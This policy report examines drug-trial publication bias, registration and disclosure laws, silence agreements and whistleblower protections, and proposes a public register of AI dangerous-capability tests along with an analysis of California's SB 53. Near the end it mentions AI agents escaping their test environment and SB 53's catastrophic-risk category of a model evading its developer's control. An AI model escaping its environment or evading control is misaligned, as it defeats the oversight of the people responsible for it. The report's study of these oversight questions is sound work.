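Universities could have refused gag clauses themselves, and in 2004 most American medical schools said they would not approve a contract that let the sponsor decide whether to publish. But a university that refuses alone may lose the trial to another hospital. Its contracts office also has to enforce the standard against its own researchers and funders, and the University of California already had a rule against such clauses when Dong signed a contract containing one. If all universities adopted the same standard, they would not lose trials to each other, though sponsors could still go to private clinics.

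### Making sponsors disclose

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil. He accused it of hiding trials in which the drug had not helped children and might have made some more likely to think about suicide. No law then required a company to publish such trials, so Spitzer relied on the state's general laws against fraud. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled in August. It paid $2.5 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size, and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online.

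The problem went beyond one company. *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression* describes how reviewers assessing the newer drugs in children had to get data on six unpublished trials through the British regulator. Doctors who relied on journals would have seen only about half of the evidence.

A few weeks after the settlement, the journal editors tried again. In *Clinical Trial Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2004) announced that their journals would consider publishing a trial only if its sponsor had listed it in a public register. Eleven journals took part, according to BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004). Trials that began after 1 July 2005 had to be registered by the time they enrolled patients, and older trials had until 13 September 2005. The editors exempted studies designed only to measure toxicity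 or how the body handles a drug.

The 2004 rule was better designed than the 2001 statement because sponsors had to decide whether to register a trial before they knew its result. A company that kept a trial off the register to hide a possible failure also gave up the chance to publish a success in a leading journal, so most companies had a strong reason to register every trial.

Deborah Zarin, who ran the American register ClinicalTrials.gov, and two colleagues counted about 13,000 trials on it in May 2005 and nearly 23,000 that October. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) cite this 73 per cent rise in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. The register had been open since 2000, so the timing is good evidence that the editors' deadline caused most of the increase. Much of the increase was a one-off, since sponsors were listing trials already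 under way. A listing also shows only that a trial exists, so a company could register a trial, get a bad result and never publish it.

The US Congress addressed this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices except the earliest, small-scale ones. The sponsor normally has to comply but can hand the duty to the lead investigator, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017. They require the sponsor to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The FDA can fine those who don't comply up to $10,000 a day.

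These duties apply regardless of the contract between the sponsor and the investigators. A sponsor with a veto over the paper must still post the results, so investigators don't have to break a gag clause or risk annoying a funder to make them public.

In a 2012 guideline, the European Commission asked sponsors to post trial results within 12 months. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 2022, made this a clear legal duty and also required a summary for the general public. Health Action International's *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe* (2022) found that regulators in seven large EU countries could fine sponsors up to €250,000, but only over drug trials launched after January 2022.

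### Whether sponsors stopped hiding failures

Measuring how many failed trials went unpublished required a complete list of trials. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who once reviewed drugs at the FDA, realised that the agency had one. A company seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, and the FDA sees the plans before the trials begin, so the company can't hide a failure or change what it was trying to measure. The agency publishes its reviews once it approves a drug, and Turner compared them with what appeared in medical journals.

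Erick Turner's 2008 study covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2002. The FDA judged about half of the trials clearly positive, and the companies published almost all of those. Of the other 37, they published only four in a way that agreed with the FDA. They left most of the rest unpublished and wrote up the others as though the drug had worked. Combined, the published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's complete data did.

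In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals. Of the 15 negative trials, journals reported seven (47 per cent) accurately, compared with 11 per cent in the older group. The published papers still exaggerated how well the drugs worked, but by about a fifth instead of a third.

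The newer trials also allow a rough test of registration itself. Eight of the 30 have no registry number in the paper's list, and six of those eight were never published in a journal. Companies published all 22 registered trials in some form. They accurately reported six of the eight negative registered trials and one of the seven negative unregistered ones. Registration should produce this pattern. But the unregistered trials were probably older, and five of the six unpublished ones tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could explain most of the difference.

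Registration can't prevent a company from reporting its results misleadingly. The two registered failures that were not reported accurately were both trials of the drug desvenlafaxine. Its maker combined them into one paper and used a different statistical method for patients who had dropped out, which produced a positive result. Turner's team combined the same two trials using the FDA's figures and found no clear benefit. The paper reported the disappointing results of the separate trials only from the fifth page of its results section onwards.

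Two other studies compared trials from before and after the 2007 law. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covers the 142 trials behind 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017) covers 183 trials of drugs for heart disease and diabetes.

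| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Neurological and psychiatric drugs: trials | 101 | 41 |
| Registered | 64% | 100% |
| Results posted on the register | 10% | 100% |
| Negative or unclear trials that companies published accurately | 12 of 29 | 5 of 6 |
| Heart and diabetes drugs: trials | 105 | 78 |
| Registered | 70% | 100% |
| Published | 89% | 97% |
| Published papers that agreed with the FDA's reading | 84% | 97% |

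The rise in posted results from 10 to 100 per cent is too large to be chance, and the law is probably the main cause, since it required posting. The figures for accurate publication are much weaker evidence of the law's effect. The psychiatric study found only six negative or unclear trials after the law, so a single misleading paper noticeably changes the percentage.

The trials after the law were also an unusual group. To count, a trial had to start or still be running late in 2007 and support a drug that won approval by the end of 2014. That leaves out drugs that took longer to win approval, perhaps because several of their trials failed, and drugs that never won it, whose sponsors have the least commercial reason to publish. Zou and colleagues also left out "failed" trials, usually those in which even an established drug did no better than a placebo, and these could easily go unpublished.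 Three of the four drugs in Turner's newer group also appear in this study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

All of these studies compare earlier trials with later ones, and a lot else changed in between. Companies faced lawsuits over hidden antidepressant trials, and Turner's 2008 study embarrassed the industry. Researchers also began publishing scores for how open each company was. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role but accept that things might have improved substantially without them. The newer antidepressant trials were also about three times as large, and journals may be more willing to publish a large trial that finds no effect.

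### Who complies, and what happens to those who don't

The law works best on companies seeking approval for a drug, because they have the most to lose by annoying the FDA. Compliance is much patchier across all the trials it covers. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of the 4,209 trials then due, and had posted results, on time or late, for 64 per cent.

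The latest American figure is a little better. In spring 2026 the FDA said that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no reported results. On 30 March it wrote to over 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that sponsors ought to publish "regardless of the data's influence on the company's share price".

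The FDA has hardly used its power to punish. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. As of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page showed no fines for any of the eight formal notices. Two went to individual doctors and none to a giant drug company. A sponsor that was a year late could in theory owe $3.65 million for one trial, and Turner's team estimated that the government could have collected over $5 billion in fines by about 2021.

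The advocacy group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to impose fines and publish its preliminary notices. In its reply, the FDA (2024) agreed to publish the notices but would not commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The agency has since become slightly more active. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reports that it sent letters to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October.

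European sponsors have done no better. Under the old guideline, they had reported results for 49.5 per cent of 7,274 trials past their deadline, according to Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting*. The new regulation is legally binding and carries possible fines, but sponsors had reported results on time for 116 of the first 234 trials due under it, according to a 2026 study described in Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. They had reported another 20 late and posted no substantive results for the other 98. This early sample may not be typical, since trials that finished so soon after the law took effect were probably short.

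Bruckner's team also opened the files that sponsors had uploaded. In 47 supposed results documents, they found that data on at least one of the trial's main outcomes, the number of participants, or both were missing. In some cases the researchers couldn't tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Regulators had apparently never checked the files' contents. A register that records only whether a document has arrived makes it easy for sponsors to upload incomplete results.

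Enforcement is weak partly because Europe has divided the job. The European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) calls compliance a shared responsibility, with national regulators supervising the trials, the European Commission overseeing the law, and the agency running the register. The agency has begun emailing reminders to sponsors and has promised to publish, by the end of 2026, how many trials have results.

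Under the older rules, some national regulators contacted sponsors directly about missing results. The advocacy group TranspariMED, quoted in RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, called these campaigns "remarkably successful", which suggests that many missing results come from neglect. The finding that drug companies reported more reliably than universities, hospitals and charities also suggests this, because those institutions usually have less to gain from hiding a failure but fewer staff to fill in forms. Makary accused companies of suppressing bad results, and some surely do, but it is hard to tell how many from the number of missing results.

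### Which approach worked better

The evidence for compulsory disclosure is much stronger. Among approved neurological and psychiatric drugs, the law raised the share of trials with posted results from a tenth to 100 per cent. About 70 per cent of all trials it very likely covers now have results, even though the FDA has not fined anyone on its list. Where no such duty applies, sponsors rarely post results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 the universities had 1,468 trials on the American register that still lacked results well after completion. US law covered only four of these. Roughly 90 per cent of the trials that were due by the paper's standard had no results on the register. Some results may have appeared in journals instead, so this may overstate how much was hidden, but the contrast with trials covered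 by the law is still large.

By comparison, Danish sponsors kept writing restrictions into their protocols at the same rate after the editors' 2001 statement. The comparison is a little unfair, because posted results are much easier to count than investigators who felt free to speak. Some investigators may have used the statement to strike out a clause, and researchers would not have known.

Each approach could have solved a different problem in the disputes of the 1990s. Dong's team had its results by the end of 1990. Under today's American deadline, the sponsor of a study like hers would have had to post them about a year later, over five years before JAMA published the paper, without her having to fight anyone. In Kahn's trial, the register would have recorded the main outcome in advance, so readers could have checked whether the company was choosing its measure afterwards.

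Registration would have helped Olivieri very little. She thought patients were in danger while they were still taking the drug, and she needed to be free to tell them at once. A summary posted a year after the trial ended would have reached them far too late. A disclosure rule also covers only what its drafters anticipated, so it might not have required a report on the liver scarring she identified later.

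Registers also need knowledgeable people to check them. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared late-stage trials in leading journals with their register entries and found that 74 per cent had at least one discrepancy in the results. Most are presumably minor or the result of carelessness. An outsider can see that two numbers differ, but often only someone who worked on the trial can explain why.

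Registration can help an investigator bound by confidentiality to speak. Because the existence of a registered trial is public, she can say that its results are overdue without revealing confidential information. If she has signed a non-disparagement clause, saying so could still breach it.

### What an AI register would list

The AI counterpart of a clinical trial is a formal test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a beginner make a pathogen. A lab could list each test in a public register before running it, and could also list outside evaluations and serious incidents there. Some laws already require AI developers to report certain incidents to officials, but a public register would also show which tests a lab had started and not finished.

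| | First entry | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a dangerous capability | The danger, a code name for the model, the type of test, and the score that would cause concern | The score, how many attempts the model had, and any change of method |
| Test by an outside evaluator | Who is testing, what access they have, and what the lab may cut from their report | The report, or the reason there isn't one |
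| Serious incident | When the lab discovered it, and what kind of system was involved | What happened, whom it affected, and what the lab changed |

If the tester's lab had registered its pathogen test and then released the model without posting a score, she could ask in public why the result was missing, and nobody could accuse her of revealing that the test existed.

The follow-up should be due when the lab releases the model, because a one-year deadline like the one for clinical trials is longer than many models stay in use. The lab should enter numbers in fixed fields, since trial sponsors in Europe could upload almost anything as a file. It should also state in advance how hard it will try to elicit the dangerous behaviour. Changing this after seeing the first results would be much like what the maker of desvenlafaxine did with the patients who dropped out of its trials.

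Evaluators could also borrow the idea of Registered Reports from scientific publishing. More than 300 journals offer or require this format, in which they review a study's plan and provisionally decide whether to publish before the work begins, though the major medical journals have been slow to adopt it. A lab and an evaluator such as METR could similarly agree to publish a report before either knew what it would contain. The lab would find it much harder to give up its veto after seeing the results.

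The comparison is imperfect in several ways. Labs run far too many informal experiments to list, so a register would have to cover only the formal rounds of testing on which a lab bases a decision, such as whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company. Labs would then have some room to keep an embarrassing round off the register by calling it informal. Drug sponsors can't easily do this because they need an ethics committee's approval before they enrol anyone, so an outside body always knows the trial exists.

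Nobody outside the labs has a complete list of their tests. Turner could measure how many antidepressant trials had gone unpublished because the FDA's files contained all of them. If no official body receives the labs' test records, a lab could register only its reassuring tests and still appear fully compliant. An inspector with access to the lab's computing logs could probably find the missing tests, since a large round of tests leaves traces. An employee who was free to report them could probably identify them too.

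The journal editors also had leverage that is hard to copy. Drug companies want to publish in prestigious journals because doctors trust them, whereas an AI lab can publish a safety report on its own website and lose few customers. Large buyers are probably best placed to take the editors' role. A government department or a hospital chain could refuse to buy a model unless the lab had registered its tests before running them, much as the editors required for drug trials. This wouldn't need a new law.

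Labs might object that a register would tell competitors which models they were building. Drug companies already tolerate the same problem, since anyone can look up which compounds they are testing. If even a code name revealed too much, a lab could file the entry confidentially with a trusted body, which would publish it when the model was released, or after a fixed time if it never was.

Enforcement should be easier for AI, because only a small number of companies build the most capable models and all of them have lawyers. The FDA had to write to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, many of them universities or individual doctors who may barely have known the rule applied to them. An AI regulator with a few staff could check every entry by hand, which neither the FDA nor the European regulators have managed to do.

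## When the law loosened silence agreements in other industries

Medicine offers little evidence of how people behave once a silence agreement stops binding them, because drug sponsors kept restricting publication after the journal editors' 2001 statement. American employment law offers more, because some states have narrowed what employers can require staff to keep quiet about since 2019, and economists have compared them with states that have not.

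*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses "NDA" for both confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses, because employers often put the two in one document. According to the survey it relies on, about 57 per cent of American workers have signed an NDA.

### What happened after three states changed the law

Laws that took effect in California in January 2019, New Jersey in March 2019 and Illinois in January 2020 barred employers from using employment contracts to hide certain illegal conduct. California's law, SB 1300, went furthest, because it covered any unlawful act in the workplace and applied to contracts that workers had already signed. The New Jersey and Illinois laws covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. All three laws still let employers protect trade secrets.

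Sockin, Sojourner and Starr used ratings from Glassdoor, where current and former employees anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. The legislatures in the three states were also passing other laws to improve workplaces, which should have raised ratings, so comparing those states with others would not have isolated the effect of loosening NDAs. They therefore also compared industries where NDAs are common, such as professional and scientific services (70 per cent of workers), with industries where they are rarer, such as construction (41 per cent). If NDAs had been suppressing complaints, ratings should have fallen most in the industries that used them most.

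In a study of about 3.7 million employer reviews from 2015 to mid-2021, laws that loosened silence agreements lowered the average rating by about 0.16 stars, or 5 per cent, in an industry with typical NDA use. Reviewers wrote 8 per cent more about the drawbacks of their jobs but no more about the advantages, and 22 per cent more of them mentioned harassment or bullying. Reviewers who left poor ratings also became about a fifth less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests that they were less afraid of their employers. The final version of the study, published in 2026, had similar results, including a 6 per cent fall in ratings, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

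The 5 per cent figure is probably less reliable than it looks. It compares a typical industry with a hypothetical one in which nobody had signed an NDA, but no industry in the data came close to that. Between construction and professional services, the estimate implies a gap of about 0.08 stars, or 2 per cent. The laws also came in the wake of the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, when many people were becoming more willing to complain. The paper attributes 20 to 30 per cent of the effect to news coverage of NDAs.

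More surprisingly, workers became more critical of things the laws did not cover. They gave lower ratings to career opportunities and senior management, though poor prospects and bad management are usually legal. Perhaps employers loosened their contracts more than the laws required. Or perhaps workers never knew exactly what their contracts forbade, and news of the change made them less nervous about criticism in general.

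The laws seem to have helped journalists too. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared press coverage of listed companies based in the three states with coverage of those based elsewhere, using 2,293 companies from 2018 to 2021. After the laws, the business press published about 0.24 more articles per company per quarter, a rise of about 6 per cent on the average of 3.9. The extra articles were about subjects such as lawsuits, crime and social responsibility, not earnings. Coverage became more negative, and more articles cited employees or anonymous sources.

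The main doubt is that reporters had other reasons to write critically about Californian companies in those years, including the size and power of the technology giants. The study controls for trends in each industry, which removes some of this problem but probably not all. Its figures on employee sources are reassuring, because a generally more negative view of big companies would not by itself make more employees talk.

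Complaints to officials also rose, though the evidence is less consistent. Sockin and colleagues found 26 per cent more sexual harassment charges at the federal agency that handles them. They also found a large rise in complaint-driven workplace safety inspections, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance, and the pandemic had given workers new dangers to report. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, later found a statistically significant increase in safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

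Critics of such laws predict that employers who can't buy silence will pay less to settle disputes, which would hurt the people the laws are meant to help. A policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) concludes that a separate California law on secret harassment settlements did not cause the dramatic harms its critics predicted. Such laws may have other drawbacks. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, found that start-ups in states that weakened NDAs hired fewer women, apparently because they feared lawsuits, though they also promoted more women. A law about safety warnings seems unlikely to have the same effect, but a lab might respond to one by letting fewer employees see its test results.

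### When speaking out costs less or pays more

Even when the law loosens a silence agreement, an employee may still lose her job for speaking out. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020) tested how much that matters by studying large increases in unemployment insurance benefits. When these increases made losing a job less painful, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Inspectors also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

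The main doubt is whether something else changed at the same time, since a state that raises benefits may also be helping workers in other ways. But a general improvement in workers' rights would not obviously have most of its effect at the companies where employees had the most to fear.

Unemployment benefits would do little for an AI researcher. California has long capped them at $450 a week, or $11,700 over the usual 26 weeks, while the tester in the earlier example stood to lose $2 million of unvested stock. Still, the finding shows that fear of dismissal keeps people quiet about dangers even when no contract requires silence.

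Money can also be used to reward people who speak out. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about a sixth of them, more than either the auditors or the securities regulator, the SEC. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee reported that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

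The False Claims Act lets anyone who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Health companies bill the government, so the Act's rewards are available to their employees. In the study, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in industries without similar rewards. Health care may also differ in other ways, such as having many employees who see the billing records, and the sample of health care frauds was small. The study also couldn't count frauds that nobody discovered.

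*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a cleaner test, using appeals court decisions that made rewards under the same Act more generous. After these decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the money did not mostly attract people with weak cases. Together with the earlier study, this is good evidence that rewards bring out information about fraud. It is less relevant to dangers that cost the government nothing, because there is no recovered money to share.

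### The SEC rule against contracts that impede reports

Rule 21F-17, the rule at the centre of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit papers, took effect in August 2011. It bars any action that impedes reports to the SEC, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC can also treat a contract's wording alone as a violation, without showing that the company sued anyone or that an employee with something to report kept quiet. The three cases below show how broadly it applies this.

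| Company | What the agreement did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KBR, an engineering contractor, 2015 | Threatened staff with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's approval | $130,000 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | Barred clients who had accepted a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 from approaching the SEC on their own initiative | $18 million |
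| Foot Locker, 2026 | Let departing staff report to the SEC, but made them give up any reward for doing so | $148,000 |

KBR was the first company to pay a penalty under SEC Rule 21F-17, in a case that Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations* describes from the whistleblower's side. J.P. Morgan paid the largest penalty so far for impeding reports, in a case about customers rather than employees. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the firm impeded hundreds of customers. J.P. Morgan settled without admitting or denying the findings.

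The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) found a violation even though the company's agreement expressly allowed staff to report. The agreement had them give up rewards for reporting, which the SEC said left them with less reason to report. The agency acknowledged that it knew of nobody whom the clause had deterred and no attempt by the company to enforce it. The penalty works out at about $1,000 for each of the roughly 148 people who signed.

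A sum that small would not matter to an AI lab, but the rule may work mainly by prompting lawyers to revise their templates. Foot Locker began removing the clause in March 2024, two months after J.P. Morgan settled and before the SEC had contacted Foot Locker. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the settlement prompted the change. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over efforts to impede reports, 11 of them in the previous fiscal year, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Foot Locker case came under a new chairman and a new administration, so the agency has not abandoned the rule.

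The rule protects only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. If the tester's lab had told investors that its model passed every biological safety test, her pathogen result would be evidence that it had misled them, and no contract could lawfully stop her from telling the SEC. If the lab had told investors nothing about the tests, she would have a much weaker claim to the rule's protection, however dangerous the model was.

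A whistleblower who goes to the press first can also lose out on an SEC award. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who tipped off a journalist about possible foreign bribery but gave the SEC the same information only after its investigation was well under way. The D.C. Circuit agreed with the SEC that he was not entitled to an award.

Other agencies have less power over contracts. Of the four agencies GAO examined, only the SEC takes direct action against restrictive agreements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, has said that clauses impeding its investigations are unenforceable, but it has no authority to protect people who talk to it from retaliation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, but it can't take complaints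 about retaliation for going to the FTC. A lab employee who helped the FTC would have to look for protection elsewhere, such as in state law.

### Limits on exit agreements

The California law in the three-state study dealt mainly with contracts that people sign to get or keep a job. SB 331, the Silenced No More Act, extended the same idea to exit agreements from 1 January 2022, with no expiry date. An employer may not use a separation agreement to stop a worker from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. If the agreement restricts what the worker may say about working conditions, it must state that they can still discuss conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. The employer must also give the worker at least five business days to consult a lawyer.

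OpenAI's 2024 exit papers gave some departing employees seven days to sign. Seven days normally include five business days, the legal minimum, so the company may have based its deadline on that. California's SB 331 had been in force for more than two years when the papers became public, but it had not stopped OpenAI from asking for lifelong promises of silence. The law lets employers forbid criticism of lawful conduct, which covers most of what former OpenAI staff would have wanted to say about risk.

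The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal law on workers' right to organise, went further in *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to 11 workers it was laying off, on condition that they did not disparage the hospital or disclose the terms. The Board ruled that offering such an agreement was illegal, whether or not the workers signed, because it asked them to give up their right to discuss their working conditions with each other and with outsiders.

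That ruling is vulnerable. In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital but declined to endorse the Board's broader reasoning, and in February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the decision broadly. Presidents appoint the Board's members, and new majorities often overturn old decisions. A researcher leaving a lab in late 2026 would be unwise to rely on the ruling without asking a lawyer. It also never covered supervisors or managers, which probably excludes anyone who led a safety team.

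### How much of this applies to warnings about AI

Most of these rules depend on the subject of the disclosure, and the tester's result fits few of them.

| Rule | What people may disclose | Would it cover the pathogen result? |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Illinois laws | Discrimination, harassment and retaliation | No |
| California's SB 1300 and SB 331 | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Perhaps, if the lab broke a law |
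| *McLaren Macomb* | Pay and working conditions | Probably not, unless the danger was to staff |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible securities violations, to the SEC only | Only if the lab may have misled investors |

The studies still give some reason to expect that lab staff would say more if their contracts restricted them less. Glassdoor reviewers became more critical even of lawful conduct, so a change in the law can affect behavior beyond its terms. AI researchers may respond less, because they have more money at stake and are more likely to ask a lawyer, who would tell them that the change did not protect criticism of lawful conduct.

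The employees also differ in what they know. Someone whose manager harassed her knows what happened, and someone who has seen a false invoice can copy it. A researcher who thinks her lab is likely to lose control of a future model has only a forecast, and colleagues with the same evidence may disagree. She may stay quiet because she is unsure or doesn't want to look foolish, and loosening her contract would not change either. Being free to discuss her doubts with outside experts first may help her more than being free to speak publicly.

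The state laws also left trade secret protections in place. This did little to restrict workers who reported harassment, since they could describe a bully without revealing how a product works. Evidence about a dangerous model often overlaps with the lab's secrets, so a similar law for AI could let researchers share many of their opinions but very little of their evidence.

Anonymity probably helped too. Holstead and colleagues found that the increase in news came from companies with more employees, where a leak is harder to trace. Anthropic has thousands of staff, but only a handful may have seen a particular test result, so a leak about it could be nearly as easy to trace as one at a small firm.

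Workplace safety is the closest match to AI risk among the subjects in these studies, because workers report hazards before anyone gets hurt. But an OSHA inspector can visit a site and check a missing guard rail against a written standard. There is no equally settled standard for how much help with a pathogen is too much for an AI model to give. That makes it harder for officials to act on a warning, and a researcher who expects nothing to happen has less reason to risk her job by giving one.

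Jeffrey Wigand's case is perhaps the nearest precedent for a warning about a lawful product. In the 1990s the tobacco company Brown & Williamson used his confidentiality agreements to try to stop him from talking about the health risks of cigarettes, and CBS shelved an interview with him because its lawyers feared a lawsuit. Selling cigarettes was legal, so none of the rules in the table would clearly have protected a warning that they were deadly. Wigand could speak more freely once he was questioned in a Mississippi lawsuit against the tobacco industry. CBS broadcast the interview in February 1996, after The Wall Street Journal had published his testimony.

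## Whistleblower laws and company policies for AI staff

Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal, like the cigarettes Jeffrey Wigand warned about. Since 2024, lawmakers in California and Congress have tried to write rules to protect staff who report such dangers, and some AI companies have published policies on how staff may raise concerns.

Suppose the tester believes that an unreleased model could escape from its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Her managers have listened to her concerns and disagree. The lab has broken no law. She wants to tell a regulator first and then, if nothing happens, a newspaper.

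Much of the criticism of these rules comes from AIWI, which supports whistleblowers and campaigns for stronger laws. Its objections are often good, but they are worth checking against the wording of the rules.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which presumably includes all the leading labs by now. Its whistleblower section, reproduced on FindLaw, protects a "covered employee" who reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from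 a catastrophic risk".

The tester's lab has broken no rules, so her protection depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. The Act's definitions, also on FindLaw, require a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
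- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The list includes escapes, but the tester still has to connect an escape to harm on that scale. The intrusion at Hugging Face was an escape, and it does not appear to have hurt anyone or cost anything like $1 billion, so a warning about a similar escape might not qualify. She would have a much better case if she could explain how this model, after escaping, might shut down hospitals or a power grid.

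*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough to trigger the law's whistleblower protections. Neither would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or of a cyberattack of any size that a human told the model to carry out.

The Act also limits who may report these dangers. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone. The tester probably qualifies, but a colleague on a product team who came across the same evidence probably doesn't. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read the phrase to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. A researcher deciding whether to call the Attorney General therefore can't be sure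 the Act covers them.

SB 53 is unusually strong on contracts. A developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. Unless another clause exempted such reports, a confidentiality agreement as broad as xAI's would break the law even if the lab never threatened the tester with it.

If the lab punished her anyway, she would have to show that her report was a contributing factor. The lab would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. That burden matters because employers nearly always have another explanation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The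 company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If SB 53 covered such a case and she showed that her objection played a part, OpenAI would need strong evidence for its account.

A judge may also order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten the whistleblower's colleagues when deciding whether to do so. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. For someone about to lose unvested stock, a quick order could be worth more than damages three years later.

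The state can fine a lab only up to $10,000 per whistleblower violation, which is 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the Act starts to treat a developer as large. The Act's other violations carry fines of up to $1 million. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent, and the lab may have to pay her legal fees if she wins.

SB 53 does much less to ensure that anyone acts on her warning. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The tester's report could therefore be fully protected and still prompt no action. California also sets no deadline for officials to reply, which AIWI argues could push frustrated insiders towards the press. Her report would stay fairly private, though, because the California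 Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from public records requests.

### The dispute over SB 53's limits

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited protection to a narrow group of safety staff, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A California Assembly committee's analysis also lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. This exclusion is serious because labs often hire contractors to attack their models and look for flaws.

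The narrowing disappointed some of the bill's early supporters. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called it "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show in advance that a risk would cause enough damage.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that if too many people qualified, more of them would use the protection unfairly, and that labs had a real interest in protecting their trade secrets. Trade secrets are a good reason to restrict whom staff may tell, but a weaker reason to restrict who may report, because a contractor who calls the Attorney General isn't giving anything to a competitor. A larger pool of reporters would probably produce more mistaken reports, but officials can discard those.

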